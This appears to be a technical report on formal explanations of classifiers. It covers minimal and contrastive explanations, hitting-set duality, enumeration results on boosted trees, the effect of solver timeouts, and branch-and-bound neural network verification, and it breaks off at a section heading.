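# Enumerating minimal explanations of neural networks with hitting sets, and the cost of solver timeouts

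## Minimal explanations and the solver queries that test them

A classifier assigns an input to one of a finite number of classes, and that class is its prediction. The input is described by a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a review or the entries on a loan application. A minimal explanation of a prediction is a set of features such that, if they keep their values, no permitted change to the other features can alter the prediction. Removing any feature from the set breaks this guarantee. To find such a set, a program has to prove that the prediction stays the same across a very large number of inputs, often infinitely many. Programs use automated solvers for these proofs, but on neural networks the solvers often run out of time.

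The most widely used explanation tools give no such guarantee. LIME and SHAP score features by their relative importance, and Anchor selects a set of features by sampling the classifier's behaviour. Marques-Silva's survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) mentions an explanation of a bank's decision that fitted both a declined application and an approved one. The survey traces the formal alternative to two teams that worked independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche compiled Bayesian network classifiers into a logical form that let them read off explanations. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva wrote the classifier as a set of constraints, queried a solver about it, and tested this approach on neural networks.

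### Definitions and names

Take a classifier f with n features and an input v = (v1, …, vn), and let c = f(v) be the prediction. An explanation depends on which other inputs count as possible, so the definitions start from a region P of inputs that contains v. To fix a feature is to hold it at its value in v, and to free it is to let it vary. For a set A of freed features, the perturbation set B(A) contains every input in P that agrees with v outside A:

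B(A) = { x in P : x_i = v_i for every feature i not in A }

Ignatiev and colleagues let a freed feature take any value in its domain. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) keeps it within a chosen distance ε of its original value, which makes B(A) a box around the input. A set of features that guarantees the prediction inside a small box may not guarantee it in a larger one, so interpreting an explanation requires knowing its perturbation set.

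A *sufficient set* is a set S of features such that f(x) = c for every x in B(A), where A is the set of features outside S. A *minimal explanation* is a sufficient set with no sufficient proper subset. One prediction can have many minimal explanations of different sizes. A *smallest explanation* is one with the fewest features, or with the lowest total weight if the user assigns a weight to each feature. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features keep their values. Marques-Silva treats a minimal explanation as an answer to "why this class?" and a contrastive explanation as an answer to "why not another?"

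In the literature, a sufficient set is also called a weak abductive explanation, and a minimal explanation is called an abductive explanation, or AXp. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists two more names for a minimal explanation: prime implicant explanation (PI-explanation), which goes back to Shih, Choi and Darwiche, and sufficient reason, which Darwiche and Hirth (2020) adopted in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. De Palma and colleagues call a sufficient set a "robust explanation" and a minimal one an "optimal robust explanation". A smallest explanation is also called a minimum-size or cardinality-minimal explanation, and a contrastive explanation is called a CXp.

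### A rule list to check by hand

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example small enough to work through without a solver. It has five features, x1 to x5, each with the possible values 0, 1 and 2. The classifier applies three rules in order:

```
if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1:   minus
otherwise, if x3 ≠ 1:   plus
otherwise:              minus
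```

The input is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The first rule applies, so the prediction is minus. Freed features may take any of their three values.

The set {1, 2} is sufficient, because the first rule applies whatever the other three features are. It is also minimal, because fixing only x1 allows the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), which gets plus, and fixing only x2 allows (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), which also gets plus. The set {3} is sufficient because the second rule can never apply if x3 = 1, and both of the other rules return minus. There is no third minimal explanation, because it would have to leave out feature 3 and at least one of features 1 and 2, and changing those two features can turn the prediction to plus. The smallest explanation is therefore {3}.

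The same reasoning gives the contrastive explanations {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Setting x1 and x3 to 0 produces plus. Neither change is enough alone, because changing only x1 leaves x3 = 1 and changing only x3 leaves the first rule in force. Features 4 and 5 occur in no explanation of either kind because they occur in no rule. Each minimal explanation shares a feature with each contrastive one, which is an instance of a general duality between the two kinds.

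### The robustness query

Each of these checks answers one kind of question. A robustness query takes a set A of freed features and poses the question whether f(x) = c for every x in B(A). The solver that works on it is a verifier, and a run can end in three ways:

- proved: no input in B(A) changes the prediction, so the features outside A form a sufficient set;
- counterexample: the verifier returns an input x in B(A) with f(x) ≠ c;
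- undecided: the verifier stops, usually at a time limit, with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

De Palma and colleagues code these outcomes as 1, −1 and 0. Ignatiev and colleagues write the query for a constraint solver by combining the constraints that describe the network with the values of the fixed features and the condition that the prediction is not c. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that no solution exists, the prediction is safe. A verifier is complete if, given unlimited time, it always either proves the prediction safe or finds a counterexample. The problem is NP-hard for neural networks, and existing verifiers can take time exponential in the size of the network, so people run even complete verifiers with a time limit.

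Nearly every algorithm in this area relies on the fact that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added to it. Suppose S is sufficient and T contains S. Fixing the features in T also fixes those in S, so every input allowed under T is also allowed under S. No input allowed under S changes the prediction, so no input allowed under T does either. It follows that if a set is not sufficient, none of its subsets is.

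Testing minimality takes far fewer queries than the definition suggests, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added to it. A sufficient set of 20 features has 1,048,575 proper subsets, and it is minimal only if none of them is sufficient. But if one of them were sufficient, adding back all but one of the missing features would give a sufficient set of 19. It is therefore enough to remove each feature in turn and check whether the other 19 are sufficient, which takes 20 queries.

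### The deletion loop

The standard way to compute one minimal explanation applies this test while it shrinks the set. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one by one:

```
free ← empty set
for each feature i, in some chosen order:
    query the verifier on B(free ∪ {i})
    if proved:
        free ← free ∪ {i}
    otherwise:
        leave i fixed
return the features not in free
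```

Marques-Silva traces this deletion loop to work by Leslie Valiant. Researchers in logic had long used it to cut an inconsistent set of formulas down to a minimal inconsistent core. The table below shows two runs of the loop on the rule list, one from feature 1 to feature 5 and one from feature 5 to feature 1.

| Query | Upward: feature to free | Still fixed | Outcome | Downward: feature to free | Still fixed | Outcome |
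|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | proved | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | proved |
| 2 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 | proved | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | proved |
| 3 | 3 | 4, 5 | counterexample | 3 | 1, 2 | proved |
| 4 | 4 | 3, 5 | proved | 2 | 1 | counterexample |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | proved | 1 | 2 | counterexample |
| Result | {3} | | | {1, 2} | | |

Both results are minimal, although the loop never retests a feature it has kept. When the upward run finds a counterexample at feature 3, it has freed only features 1 and 2. Freeing features 4 and 5 later only enlarges the perturbation set, which still contains the old counterexample. A feature that was necessary when the loop tested it is therefore still necessary at the end.

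Which minimal explanation the loop finds depends only on the order of the features. It can find any of them, because an order that starts with all the features outside a given minimal explanation will free exactly those features. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (2025), which applies the same loop to decisions about individual applicants, warns that the result need not be the explanation with the fewest features, and the downward run is an example of this.

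The loop makes one query per feature, so five for the rule list and 784 for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, which De Palma and colleagues use on large networks, the loop could take about 13 hours on such an image. Finding the smallest explanation is harder. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) attributes this to the need to search among all the minimal explanations, and Ignatiev and colleagues state that the number of solver calls is exponential in the worst case.

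A reversed version of the loop finds contrastive explanations. It starts with every feature free and tries fixing them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if changing the remaining free features can still change the prediction. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2021) run it on the same rule list in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*. Feature 1 can be fixed because changing x2 and x3 can still change the prediction to plus. Features 2 and 3 have to stay free, and features 4 and 5 can be fixed, so the result after five queries is {2, 3}.

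### What the loop does with an undecided query

The pseudocode frees a feature only after a proof, so it treats an undecided query like a counterexample and leaves the feature fixed. This is the usual convention, and it keeps the final set sufficient however many queries go undecided, because every feature outside the set was freed with a proof. If all the queries go undecided, the loop returns every feature, which is sufficient but useless as an explanation. If the loop instead freed a feature whenever the verifier ran out of time, a timeout at feature 3 in the upward run could leave it with a set that is not sufficient.

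Under the convention, the returned set may not be minimal. Suppose that in the upward run the verifier fails to decide the query for feature 4. The loop keeps feature 4, then frees feature 5, and returns {3, 4}. That set guarantees the prediction, but so does {3} alone, and the explanation now includes a feature that the classifier does not use. If the verifier had instead timed out on feature 3, the loop would still have returned {3}, but the run would not have shown that {3} was minimal, because proving minimality requires a counterexample for every feature in the set.

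De Palma and colleagues show the same effect on a small network with nine input features, trained on a breast cancer dataset. Their loop frees features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for feature 6, times out on feature 7, frees feature 8 and times out again on feature 9. The result is {6, 7, 9}, though 7 and 9 may be unnecessary.

Only features with undecided queries can be superfluous in the returned set, because a feature with a genuine counterexample belongs to every minimal explanation inside that set. Two timeouts can therefore add at most two superfluous features. On a large network, however, undecided queries can outnumber decided ones.

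### Why one explanation is not enough

A single minimal explanation is true of the classifier but can omit what the user most needs to know. Darwiche and Hirth describe an admissions classifier that accepts applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features that should not affect the decision. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, so her admission has two minimal explanations, {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. Someone who sees only the first has no reason to suspect bias. The second shows that hometown can affect the decision. Among applicants with good grades who are not male and failed the exam, the classifier admits only those from a rich hometown.

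Darwiche and Hirth use minimal explanations to test for two kinds of bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features would reverse it, and they prove that this happens exactly when every minimal explanation of the decision contains a protected feature. They call a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision, which it does if any minimal explanation of any decision contains a protected feature. Finding only {grades, exam} therefore shows that Lisa's admission was unbiased, but the classifier could still be biased. Finding only {grades, hometown} shows that the classifier is biased, but her admission may not have depended on her hometown. In a larger example in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), an applicant named Robin has five minimal explanations, three of which contain a protected feature. Whether a deletion loop finds one of those three depends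 on the order in which it visits the features.

A full list also makes it possible to score each feature. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by the share of all minimal explanations that contain it. In the rule list, features 1, 2 and 3 each score one half, and features 4 and 5 score zero. If {3} were the only explanation found, feature 3 would score one and the other four would score zero, so an incomplete list can distort the scores badly.

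Listing every minimal explanation takes a lot of computation, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. The bias test also requires each explanation on the list to be minimal. If feature 4 of the rule list were protected, the set {3, 4} that the loop returned after a timeout would look like proof that the classifier is biased, but only because the verifier did not finish a query.

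## Listing every explanation of a boosted-tree classifier

A program can list every minimal explanation of a prediction if it collects the contrastive explanations along the way, because each list determines the other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, also published as *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, and used the result to build an enumeration algorithm. They tested the algorithm on boosted trees, classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. A solver can settle a robustness query about such a model in a few hundredths of a second, so the results show how much computation full enumeration takes when no query times out.

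### Origins in fault diagnosis

The idea comes from the diagnosis of faulty equipment. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), Raymond Reiter studied systems that do not behave as designed. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the fault. Suppose a torch with only two parts, a battery and a bulb, stays dark. The two cannot both be working, so {battery, bulb} is a conflict, and the diagnoses are {battery} and {bulb}.

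A *hitting set* of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. It is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. Reiter showed that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. Marques-Silva applies this to explanations by treating each feature as a component that "works" if it keeps its value, and a prediction other than c as the observation to account for. A minimal conflict is then a minimal explanation, and a diagnosis is a contrastive explanation.

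The same relationship holds for inconsistent sets of constraints in which some are hard and a user may drop the others. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a minimal set of droppable constraints that contradicts the hard ones. A minimal correction set is a minimal set of droppable constraints whose removal restores consistency. In an example from Marques-Silva's survey, the droppable constraints state that p, q and r are all true, while the hard ones state that p and q can't both be true, and nor can p and r. The minimal unsatisfiable subsets are {p, q} and {p, r}. The minimal correction sets are {p} and {q, r}, since dropping either p or both q and r removes both contradictions. Each minimal correction set is a minimal hitting set of the minimal unsatisfiable subsets, and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues credit this pairing to Reiter and to a 2003 paper by Birnbaum and Lozinskii.

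A robustness query has the same form. The hard constraints encode the classifier and require a prediction other than c, and each droppable constraint fixes one feature at its value in the input. Together, these constraints are inconsistent because the classifier predicts c for the input. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a minimal explanation, and a minimal correction set is a contrastive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues' proof is therefore one line that cites Reiter's theorem.

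### A direct proof

The result also has a short proof that needs no background in diagnosis. Fix an input v with prediction c, and say that a set A of features *can flip* the prediction if B(A) contains an input of another class. The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that can flip it. The proof rests on two facts:

- A set S is sufficient exactly when the features outside S cannot flip the prediction. This restates the definition.
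- If A can flip the prediction, so can every set that contains A, because freeing more features only enlarges the perturbation set. This property is monotonicity.

Every sufficient set of features hits every contrastive explanation. To see why, suppose that a contrastive explanation Y lies entirely outside a set S. The prediction can flip when the features in Y are free to change. By monotonicity, it can also flip when all features outside S are free to change, so S is not sufficient.

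If S is not sufficient, changing the features outside S can flip the prediction. We can remove features from this outside set one at a time, as long as changing the remaining ones can still flip the prediction. When no more can be removed, the remaining features form a contrastive explanation. It lies outside S, so S does not hit it. Every set that hits all the contrastive explanations is therefore sufficient.

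Together, the two arguments show that the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. The minimal explanations are the minimal sufficient sets, so they are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

The reverse statement has the same proof with the roles exchanged. If a set of features Y shares no feature with some minimal explanation S, the features outside Y include all of S, so they are sufficient and Y cannot flip the prediction. Conversely, if Y cannot flip the prediction, the features outside Y are sufficient and therefore contain a minimal explanation, which shares no feature with Y. The sets that can flip the prediction are therefore the hitting sets of the minimal explanations, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets.

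In the rule list, the contrastive explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Feature 3 alone hits both. A hitting set without feature 3 must contain both 1 and 2. The minimal hitting sets, {3} and {1, 2}, are the two minimal explanations.

### Where the duality holds and what follows from it

The argument holds for any kind of classifier and requires only that the perturbation sets be monotone. Boxes meet this requirement because each freed feature ranges over its own interval regardless of the others. So does any other fixed region P, because B(A) consists of the inputs in P that agree with v outside A. Monotonicity can fail if the region changes with the number of freed features. Suppose a user permits a total change of 1 and divides it equally among the freed features. One freed feature can move by 1, but two can move by only 0.5 each, which may be too little to change the prediction.

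*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) states the duality for changes within a distance ε of the input, which is the form that enumeration for image networks uses. If no input within that distance changes the prediction, there are no contrastive explanations, and the only minimal explanation is the empty set. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves the duality for inputs in which some features have no value.

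By hitting-set duality, a feature occurs in some minimal explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one. If feature i belongs to a minimal explanation S, then S without i shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Since S does share a feature with Y, that feature must be i. The same argument proves the converse. Ignatiev and colleagues also point out that the contrastive explanations of size one are exactly the features that occur in every minimal explanation. A user can therefore find these features without computing any minimal explanations.

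The duality also gives a shortcut for Darwiche and Hirth's test for bias, which counts a decision as biased if every minimal explanation contains a protected feature. The protected features hit every minimal explanation exactly when changing only those features can flip the decision. One robustness query that frees only the protected features can therefore test for bias without listing any explanations.

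With more than two classes, a user may want to know why the prediction was c rather than some particular class d. Ignatiev and colleagues call the answer a targeted contrastive explanation and note that their theorem does not cover it. The proof above does not carry over because the minimal hitting sets of the targeted explanations are the minimal sets of features that rule out d when fixed, and fixing them may still allow a third class. A program can still compute one targeted explanation by starting with every feature free and fixing features for as long as some input still gets class d. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) instead answer such questions by computing causes for both classes and comparing them.

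### The enumeration loop

The duality suggests a simple plan, which is to find all the contrastive explanations and then compute their minimal hitting sets. But there may be so many contrastive explanations that the program never reaches the second step. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore adapted a method for listing unsatisfiable subsets that builds both lists together:

```
contrastive ← empty list
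minimal ← empty list
repeat:
    H ← a minimal set that hits every set in contrastive
        and contains no set in minimal
    if no such H exists: stop
    query the verifier on B(all features outside H)
    if proved:
        report H and add it to minimal
    if counterexample x:
        Y ← the features in which x differs from v
        shrink Y to a contrastive explanation
        report Y and add it to contrastive
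```

The set H is a candidate minimal explanation, based on the contrastive explanations found so far. If H is not an explanation, the counterexample yields a contrastive explanation that shares no features with H. To shrink Y, the program runs the reversed deletion loop on the features in Y and keeps all other features fixed. Adding H to the list of minimal explanations blocks H and all its supersets from later rounds.

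The table shows a run on the rule list for the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), where the prediction is minus. When several hitting sets are possible, the run uses one with the fewest features.

| Round | Known contrastive explanations | Candidate H | Outcome | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | {} | counterexample (0, 1, 0, 2, 0) | contrastive {1, 3} |
| 2 | {1, 3} | {1} | counterexample (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | contrastive {2, 3} |
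| 3 | {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {3} | proved | minimal {3} |
| 4 | {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {1, 2} | proved | minimal {1, 2} |
| 5 | {1, 3}, {2, 3} | none left | stop | |

In round 1 there are no contrastive explanations to hit yet, so the candidate is the empty set and every feature is free. The counterexample differs from the input in features 1, 3, 4 and 5. Resetting features 4 and 5 to their original values does not restore the prediction minus, but then resetting either 1 or 3 does, so Y shrinks to {1, 3}. Both {1} and {3} hit this set, and in this run the algorithm tries {1}. The next counterexample changes features 2 and 3, and neither change alone flips the prediction, so {2, 3} is the second contrastive explanation. Only {3} hits both explanations with a single feature, and the verifier proves it sufficient. The next candidate may not contain feature 3, so it needs both 1 and 2, and the verifier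 proves {1, 2} sufficient as well.

The loop stops in round 5 because no candidate is left. A candidate would have to hit {1, 3} and {2, 3} without containing {3} or {1, 2}, but any set that hits both without feature 3 must contain both 1 and 2. The run takes ten queries, four to test candidates and six to shrink the two counterexamples. The deletion loop takes five queries to find one explanation of the same prediction.

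A set H that passes its test is always minimal. If a proper subset of H were sufficient, it would hit every contrastive explanation, including the known ones, and like H it would contain no blocked set. It would then be a smaller valid candidate, which contradicts the choice of H as minimal. Each round also produces a new result, because H contains no minimal explanation already reported, and any contrastive explanation found in that round lies outside H, while H hits all the known ones.

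Both lists are complete when the loop stops, because a missing explanation of either kind would leave a candidate to try. A missing minimal explanation would itself be a candidate, since it would hit every known contrastive explanation and contain no reported minimal one. If a contrastive explanation Y were missing, the set of all features outside Y would be a candidate. That set hits every known contrastive explanation, because none of them lies inside Y, and it contains no minimal explanation, because changing the features in Y can flip the prediction.

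### How much work enumeration can take

Each round adds one entry to one of the lists, so the number of rounds equals the total number of explanations of both kinds, plus a last round that finds nothing. That total can be exponential in the number of features. For example, suppose a classifier has 20 features in ten pairs and keeps its prediction as long as at least one feature in each pair keeps its value. The ten pairs are the contrastive explanations. Each minimal explanation consists of one feature from each pair, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 minimal explanations. With 784 pixels in 392 pairs, there would be about 10^118.

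Contrastive explanations can also far outnumber minimal ones. Suppose the 20 features form ten pairs, and the classifier keeps its prediction as long as both features in at least one pair keep their values. The prediction then has ten minimal explanations and 1,024 contrastive ones. A program that found all the contrastive explanations first would do most of its work before reporting any minimal ones.

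Computing hitting sets is difficult even without a classifier. The list of minimal hitting sets can be very long, so complexity theorists measure running time against the combined size of the input and output. No one knows whether an algorithm can list all minimal hitting sets in time polynomial in that combined size. *Computational Aspects of Monotone Dualization* (Eiter, Makino and Gottlob, 2006) described the problem as open for more than 25 years, and *Polynomial-time satisfiability for a special case of Positive∧Negative* (2026) still calls it a notorious open question.

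The best-known partial answer is a quasi-polynomial algorithm from Fredman and Khachiyan's *On the Complexity of Dualization of Monotone Disjunctive Normal Forms* (1996). For a combined size N, its running time is N raised to a power that grows no faster than log N. This is slower than any polynomial but far faster than an exponential, and Eiter and colleagues take it as a sign that the problem is probably not co-NP-hard. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016) surveys about twenty algorithms and compares the available software.

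*On Generating the Irredundant Conjunctive and Disjunctive Normal Forms of Monotone Boolean Functions* (Gurvich and Khachiyan, 1995) addresses a problem closer to the enumeration loop. It shows how to extend two dual lists together for a monotone yes-or-no function that an algorithm can evaluate at any point. If each evaluation takes polynomial time, finding the next entry takes quasi-polynomial time in the size of the lists so far. Testing whether a set of features is sufficient means evaluating such a function. For a neural network, however, each evaluation is an NP-hard robustness query, so the result limits the number of queries but not the time they take.

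Choosing a hitting set with the fewest features is also NP-hard. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as many constraints as possible, and mixed-integer programming solvers can find such a set in practice. If every candidate is chosen this way, the first to pass its test is a smallest explanation.

Contrastive explanations are easier to obtain than minimal ones. A single input can show that changing a set of features flips the prediction, so a solver can search for the set and the input together. To list contrastive explanations directly, a program finds one, adds a constraint that at least one feature in that explanation keeps its value, and searches again. Ignatiev and colleagues know of no comparable direct method for minimal explanations, each of which requires a proof that covers every permitted input.

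The two kinds of explanation also differ in how many solver calls it takes to find one. A binary search on the number of changed features finds a contrastive explanation in a logarithmic number of calls, about ten for 784 pixels. All known methods for finding one minimal explanation need a linear number in the worst case.

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can list all the contrastive explanations of a single decision tree's prediction in polynomial time. For each path to another class, the program collects the features whose values in the input block that path, then discards any set that contains another. This method does not work for the tree's minimal explanations. It also does not work for boosted trees, because their prediction depends on a sum of scores and no single path determines the class.

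### Results on six datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues trained their boosted trees with XGBoost, a widely used program for this kind of model. They used 50 trees of depth 3 per class; more or deeper trees did not noticeably improve accuracy. They wrote each model as arithmetic constraints, sent the queries to the solver Z3, and computed the hitting sets with the MaxSAT solver RC2.

The six datasets describe people or emails. Adult concerns whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, Lending whether a loan turns out bad, and German whether an applicant is a good credit risk. Recidivism concerns whether a released prisoner will reoffend, and Compas whether a defendant will. Spambase concerns whether an email is spam. The program listed every minimal and every contrastive explanation for all 17,811 inputs.

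| Dataset | Inputs | Minimal explanations per input (average size) | Contrastive explanations per input (average size) | Solver calls per input, average (maximum) | Seconds per input, average (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 9.4 (5.3) | 11.9 (2.4) | 88.4 (581) | 1.4 (13.1) |
| Lending | 4,414 | 1.8 (1.9) | 2.0 (1.4) | 15.8 (73) | 0.1 (0.8) |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 16.4 (6.4) | 21.1 (2.6) | 157.4 (1,426) | 1.0 (8.9) |
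| Compas | 778 | 2.5 (3.8) | 4.6 (1.5) | 27.3 (134) | 0.1 (0.5) |
| German | 1,000 | 59.2 (7.5) | 66.8 (3.6) | 748.2 (7,829) | 16.9 (193.0) |
| Spambase | 2,344 | 8.1 (4.6) | 10.6 (2.3) | 75.2 (353) | 2.9 (23.1) |

The exponential worst case did not occur. Even on the German dataset, the average input had 59.2 minimal explanations and 66.8 contrastive ones. The whole experiment took just under ten hours. Full enumeration on German took 16.9 seconds on average and more than three minutes for the slowest input, so Ignatiev and colleagues' statement that it takes at most a couple of seconds on average does not hold for that dataset.

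Most of the solver calls probably went into shrinking counterexamples. An average German input needed about 126 rounds, one for each explanation of either kind, but took 748 calls. If each round used one call to test its candidate, the other 622 were used to shrink counterexamples to the 66.8 contrastive explanations, or about nine calls each.

Every dataset had more contrastive explanations than minimal ones, but the contrastive ones were smaller, and many contained a single feature. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer them for this reason. An applicant in the German data would read sets of 3.6 features on average instead of 7.5, although either list would have about 60 entries.

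These results depend on fast queries and few features. Each call took between 4 and 39 milliseconds on average, including the time spent computing hitting sets. To keep the task manageable, Ignatiev and colleagues reduced each Spambase email to the ten words that another classifier had ranked as most influential. The experiment therefore supports enumeration for boosted trees on small records, but it gives little idea of how many explanations an input with hundreds of features would have.

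### Checking SHAP scores against contrastive explanations

For each image, Ignatiev and colleagues generated only the first 2,000 contrastive explanations, in order of size, and used them to examine the scores that SHAP assigns to pixels. Their 2021 poster presents this as a way of debugging SHAP. A partial list is still useful because every contrastive explanation comes with an actual input that changes the prediction.

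In one experiment, a boosted-tree model had to tell real handwritten digits from fakes generated by a neural network, and it reached 80% accuracy on test images. SHAP gave high scores to pixels all over the image, including some at the edges, where a digit has no ink. For a real 6, many of these edge pixels were contrastive explanations of size one, so changing any one of them was enough to turn the prediction to "fake". SHAP scores alone could not show that one pixel was enough. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels at the edges of its images, and the classifier had learned to rely on this defect.

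Ignatiev and colleagues then measured the overlap on 100 random images. For each image, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, an average of 60 pixels, and compared them with the same number of pixels with the highest SHAP scores. The two sets shared 40% of their pixels. For a second model, which told the digit 3 from the digit 5 with 97% accuracy, the sets had 38 pixels on average and shared 60%.

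They regard this as a significant correlation, since two random sets of these sizes among 784 pixels would share only about 8% and 5%. The 5% baseline is too low for the second model. Its 50 trees of depth 3 can test at most 350 different pixels, and a pixel that no tree tests cannot belong to a contrastive explanation. Choosing randomly among 350 pixels would give an overlap of about 11%, still far below 60%. The pixels outside the overlap do not prove SHAP wrong, because they may occur in larger contrastive explanations that the comparison left out.

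### The global duality of 2019

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved a related duality a year before the result on minimal and contrastive explanations. It concerns explanations that do not refer to any particular input. An *absolute explanation* of a class is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class for every input with those values. The paper uses "counterexample" for a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other class. This report calls it a *global counterexample*, because a verifier's counterexample is a single complete input.

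Two sets of feature values *break* each other if they assign different values to at least one feature. By the theorem, every absolute explanation breaks every global counterexample. If some pair did not break each other, an input could match both sets and would have to belong to two classes. A program can compute the full list of either kind from the full list of the other by finding the minimal consistent sets that break every set in that list.

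The rule list shows how the global and local results differ. The absolute explanations of minus are {x1 = 1, x2 = 1} and {x3 = 1}. A global counterexample must set x3, and either x1 or x2, to 0 or 2. There are eight such counterexamples, including {x1 = 0, x3 = 2}. The single input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) has only two contrastive explanations, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, because a contrastive explanation names the features to change and leaves their new values open. In the local duality, the two kinds of explanation therefore only have to share a feature, whereas a global explanation and counterexample must give a shared feature different values.

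The 2019 paper also links global counterexamples to adversarial examples, which are inputs close to a given one that receive a different prediction. A program finds a closest adversarial example by picking, from all the global counterexamples, the one nearest to the input and leaving every feature that the counterexample does not include at its original value.

The experiment in this paper used small neural networks that distinguish the digits 5 and 6, with a mixed-integer programming solver as the verifier. Because the full lists would have been very long, Ignatiev and colleagues reduced every pixel to black or white and let only a small patch vary, 20 pixels for an image of a 5 and 7 for an image of a 6. For the 5, each of the 20 pixels was an explanation by itself, because a single black pixel in the patch guaranteed the prediction. The only global counterexample set all 20 to white. The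 6 behaved the same way with the colours reversed. The result shows the duality clearly, but the test was easy, because 20 black-or-white pixels allow only 1,048,576 images, few enough to run through the network one by one.

### Undecided queries in the enumeration loop

The enumeration loop has no step for handling a query that the solver leaves undecided. The boosted-tree experiment did not need one because the program completed the lists for every input. The effect of a timeout would depend on where in the loop it happened.

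If the solver times out while the loop is shrinking a counterexample, the loop can keep the feature it was testing in Y and record a set that can flip the prediction but may not be minimal. Every sufficient set still hits Y, so the loop can still reach every minimal explanation, and the argument that each reported H is minimal still holds. The only harm is that the list of contrastive explanations may contain sets with superfluous features.

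A timeout on the candidate H is more serious. The verifier has neither proved H sufficient nor produced a contrastive explanation that H misses, so the program may choose H again in the next round. If the program discards H and all its supersets, it may lose H or a minimal explanation that contains H. If it discards only H, a later candidate that contains H may pass the test, and the program would report that candidate as minimal although H alone might be sufficient. Either way, the final list no longer has the guarantees that Darwiche and Hirth's bias tests and the feature scores rely on.

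The verifier is also likely to time out on candidates when inputs are large. The enumeration loop fixes only the features in H, unlike the deletion loop, which starts with every feature fixed and frees them gradually. On an image of 784 pixels, a candidate of ten pixels leaves 774 free, so the verifier must check nearly the largest possible perturbation set. If every query ran to the 60-second limit that De Palma and colleagues use for large networks, the 748 calls for an average German input would take more than 12 hours instead of 17 seconds.

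## Why queries over large perturbation sets time out

Queries about boosted trees are fast, but a robustness query about an image network can run for minutes or hours without an answer. Most current neural network verifiers use branch and bound. They estimate how far the network's output can move, and if the estimate is too rough to settle the query, they split the problem in two and try again on each half. Letting more features vary tends to make the first estimate rougher, and each further level of splits can double the remaining work.

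### Branch and bound step by step

Each unit in a ReLU network computes a pre-activation z, which is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The unit then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so a positive z passes unchanged and a negative z becomes 0. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The *margin* of an input is the score of the original class minus the highest score among the other classes. A prediction is safe if the margin is positive everywhere in the perturbation set.

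If the sign of every pre-activation z were known, each unit would either copy its z or output 0, the scores would be linear functions of the input, and linear programming could find the lowest margin quickly. The difficulty comes only from *unstable* ReLUs, whose z can be negative or positive within the perturbation set. A ReLU is *stable* if its z keeps one sign over the whole set.

De Palma and colleagues describe the basic loop. With a time limit added, it looks like this:

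```
open ← list containing the whole query
while open is not empty:
    if time is up: return undecided
    take a subproblem out of open
    search for a counterexample; if found: return it
    compute a lower bound on the margin
    if the bound is 0 or less:
        choose an unstable ReLU with pre-activation z
        add two subproblems to open, one with z ≥ 0, one with z < 0
return proved
```

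The search for a counterexample is usually a gradient attack, which changes the input in small steps that lower the margin. The lower bound comes from a quick calculation that may underestimate the lowest margin but never overestimates it. A positive bound therefore proves that the subproblem contains no counterexample, and the verifier can drop it. A negative bound means either that the attack missed a counterexample or that the bound is too loose. Splitting on a ReLU removes the uncertainty about that unit, because it is linear in each half. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every unstable ReLU, linear programming gives the exact answer, so the loop always reaches an answer if it has unlimited time.

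The order in which the verifier takes subproblems matters only if a counterexample exists, because on a safe query it has to clear every subproblem. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) proposes starting with the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It also proposes a variant that tries some lower-ranked subproblems in case the ranking is wrong.

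### A search with two hidden units

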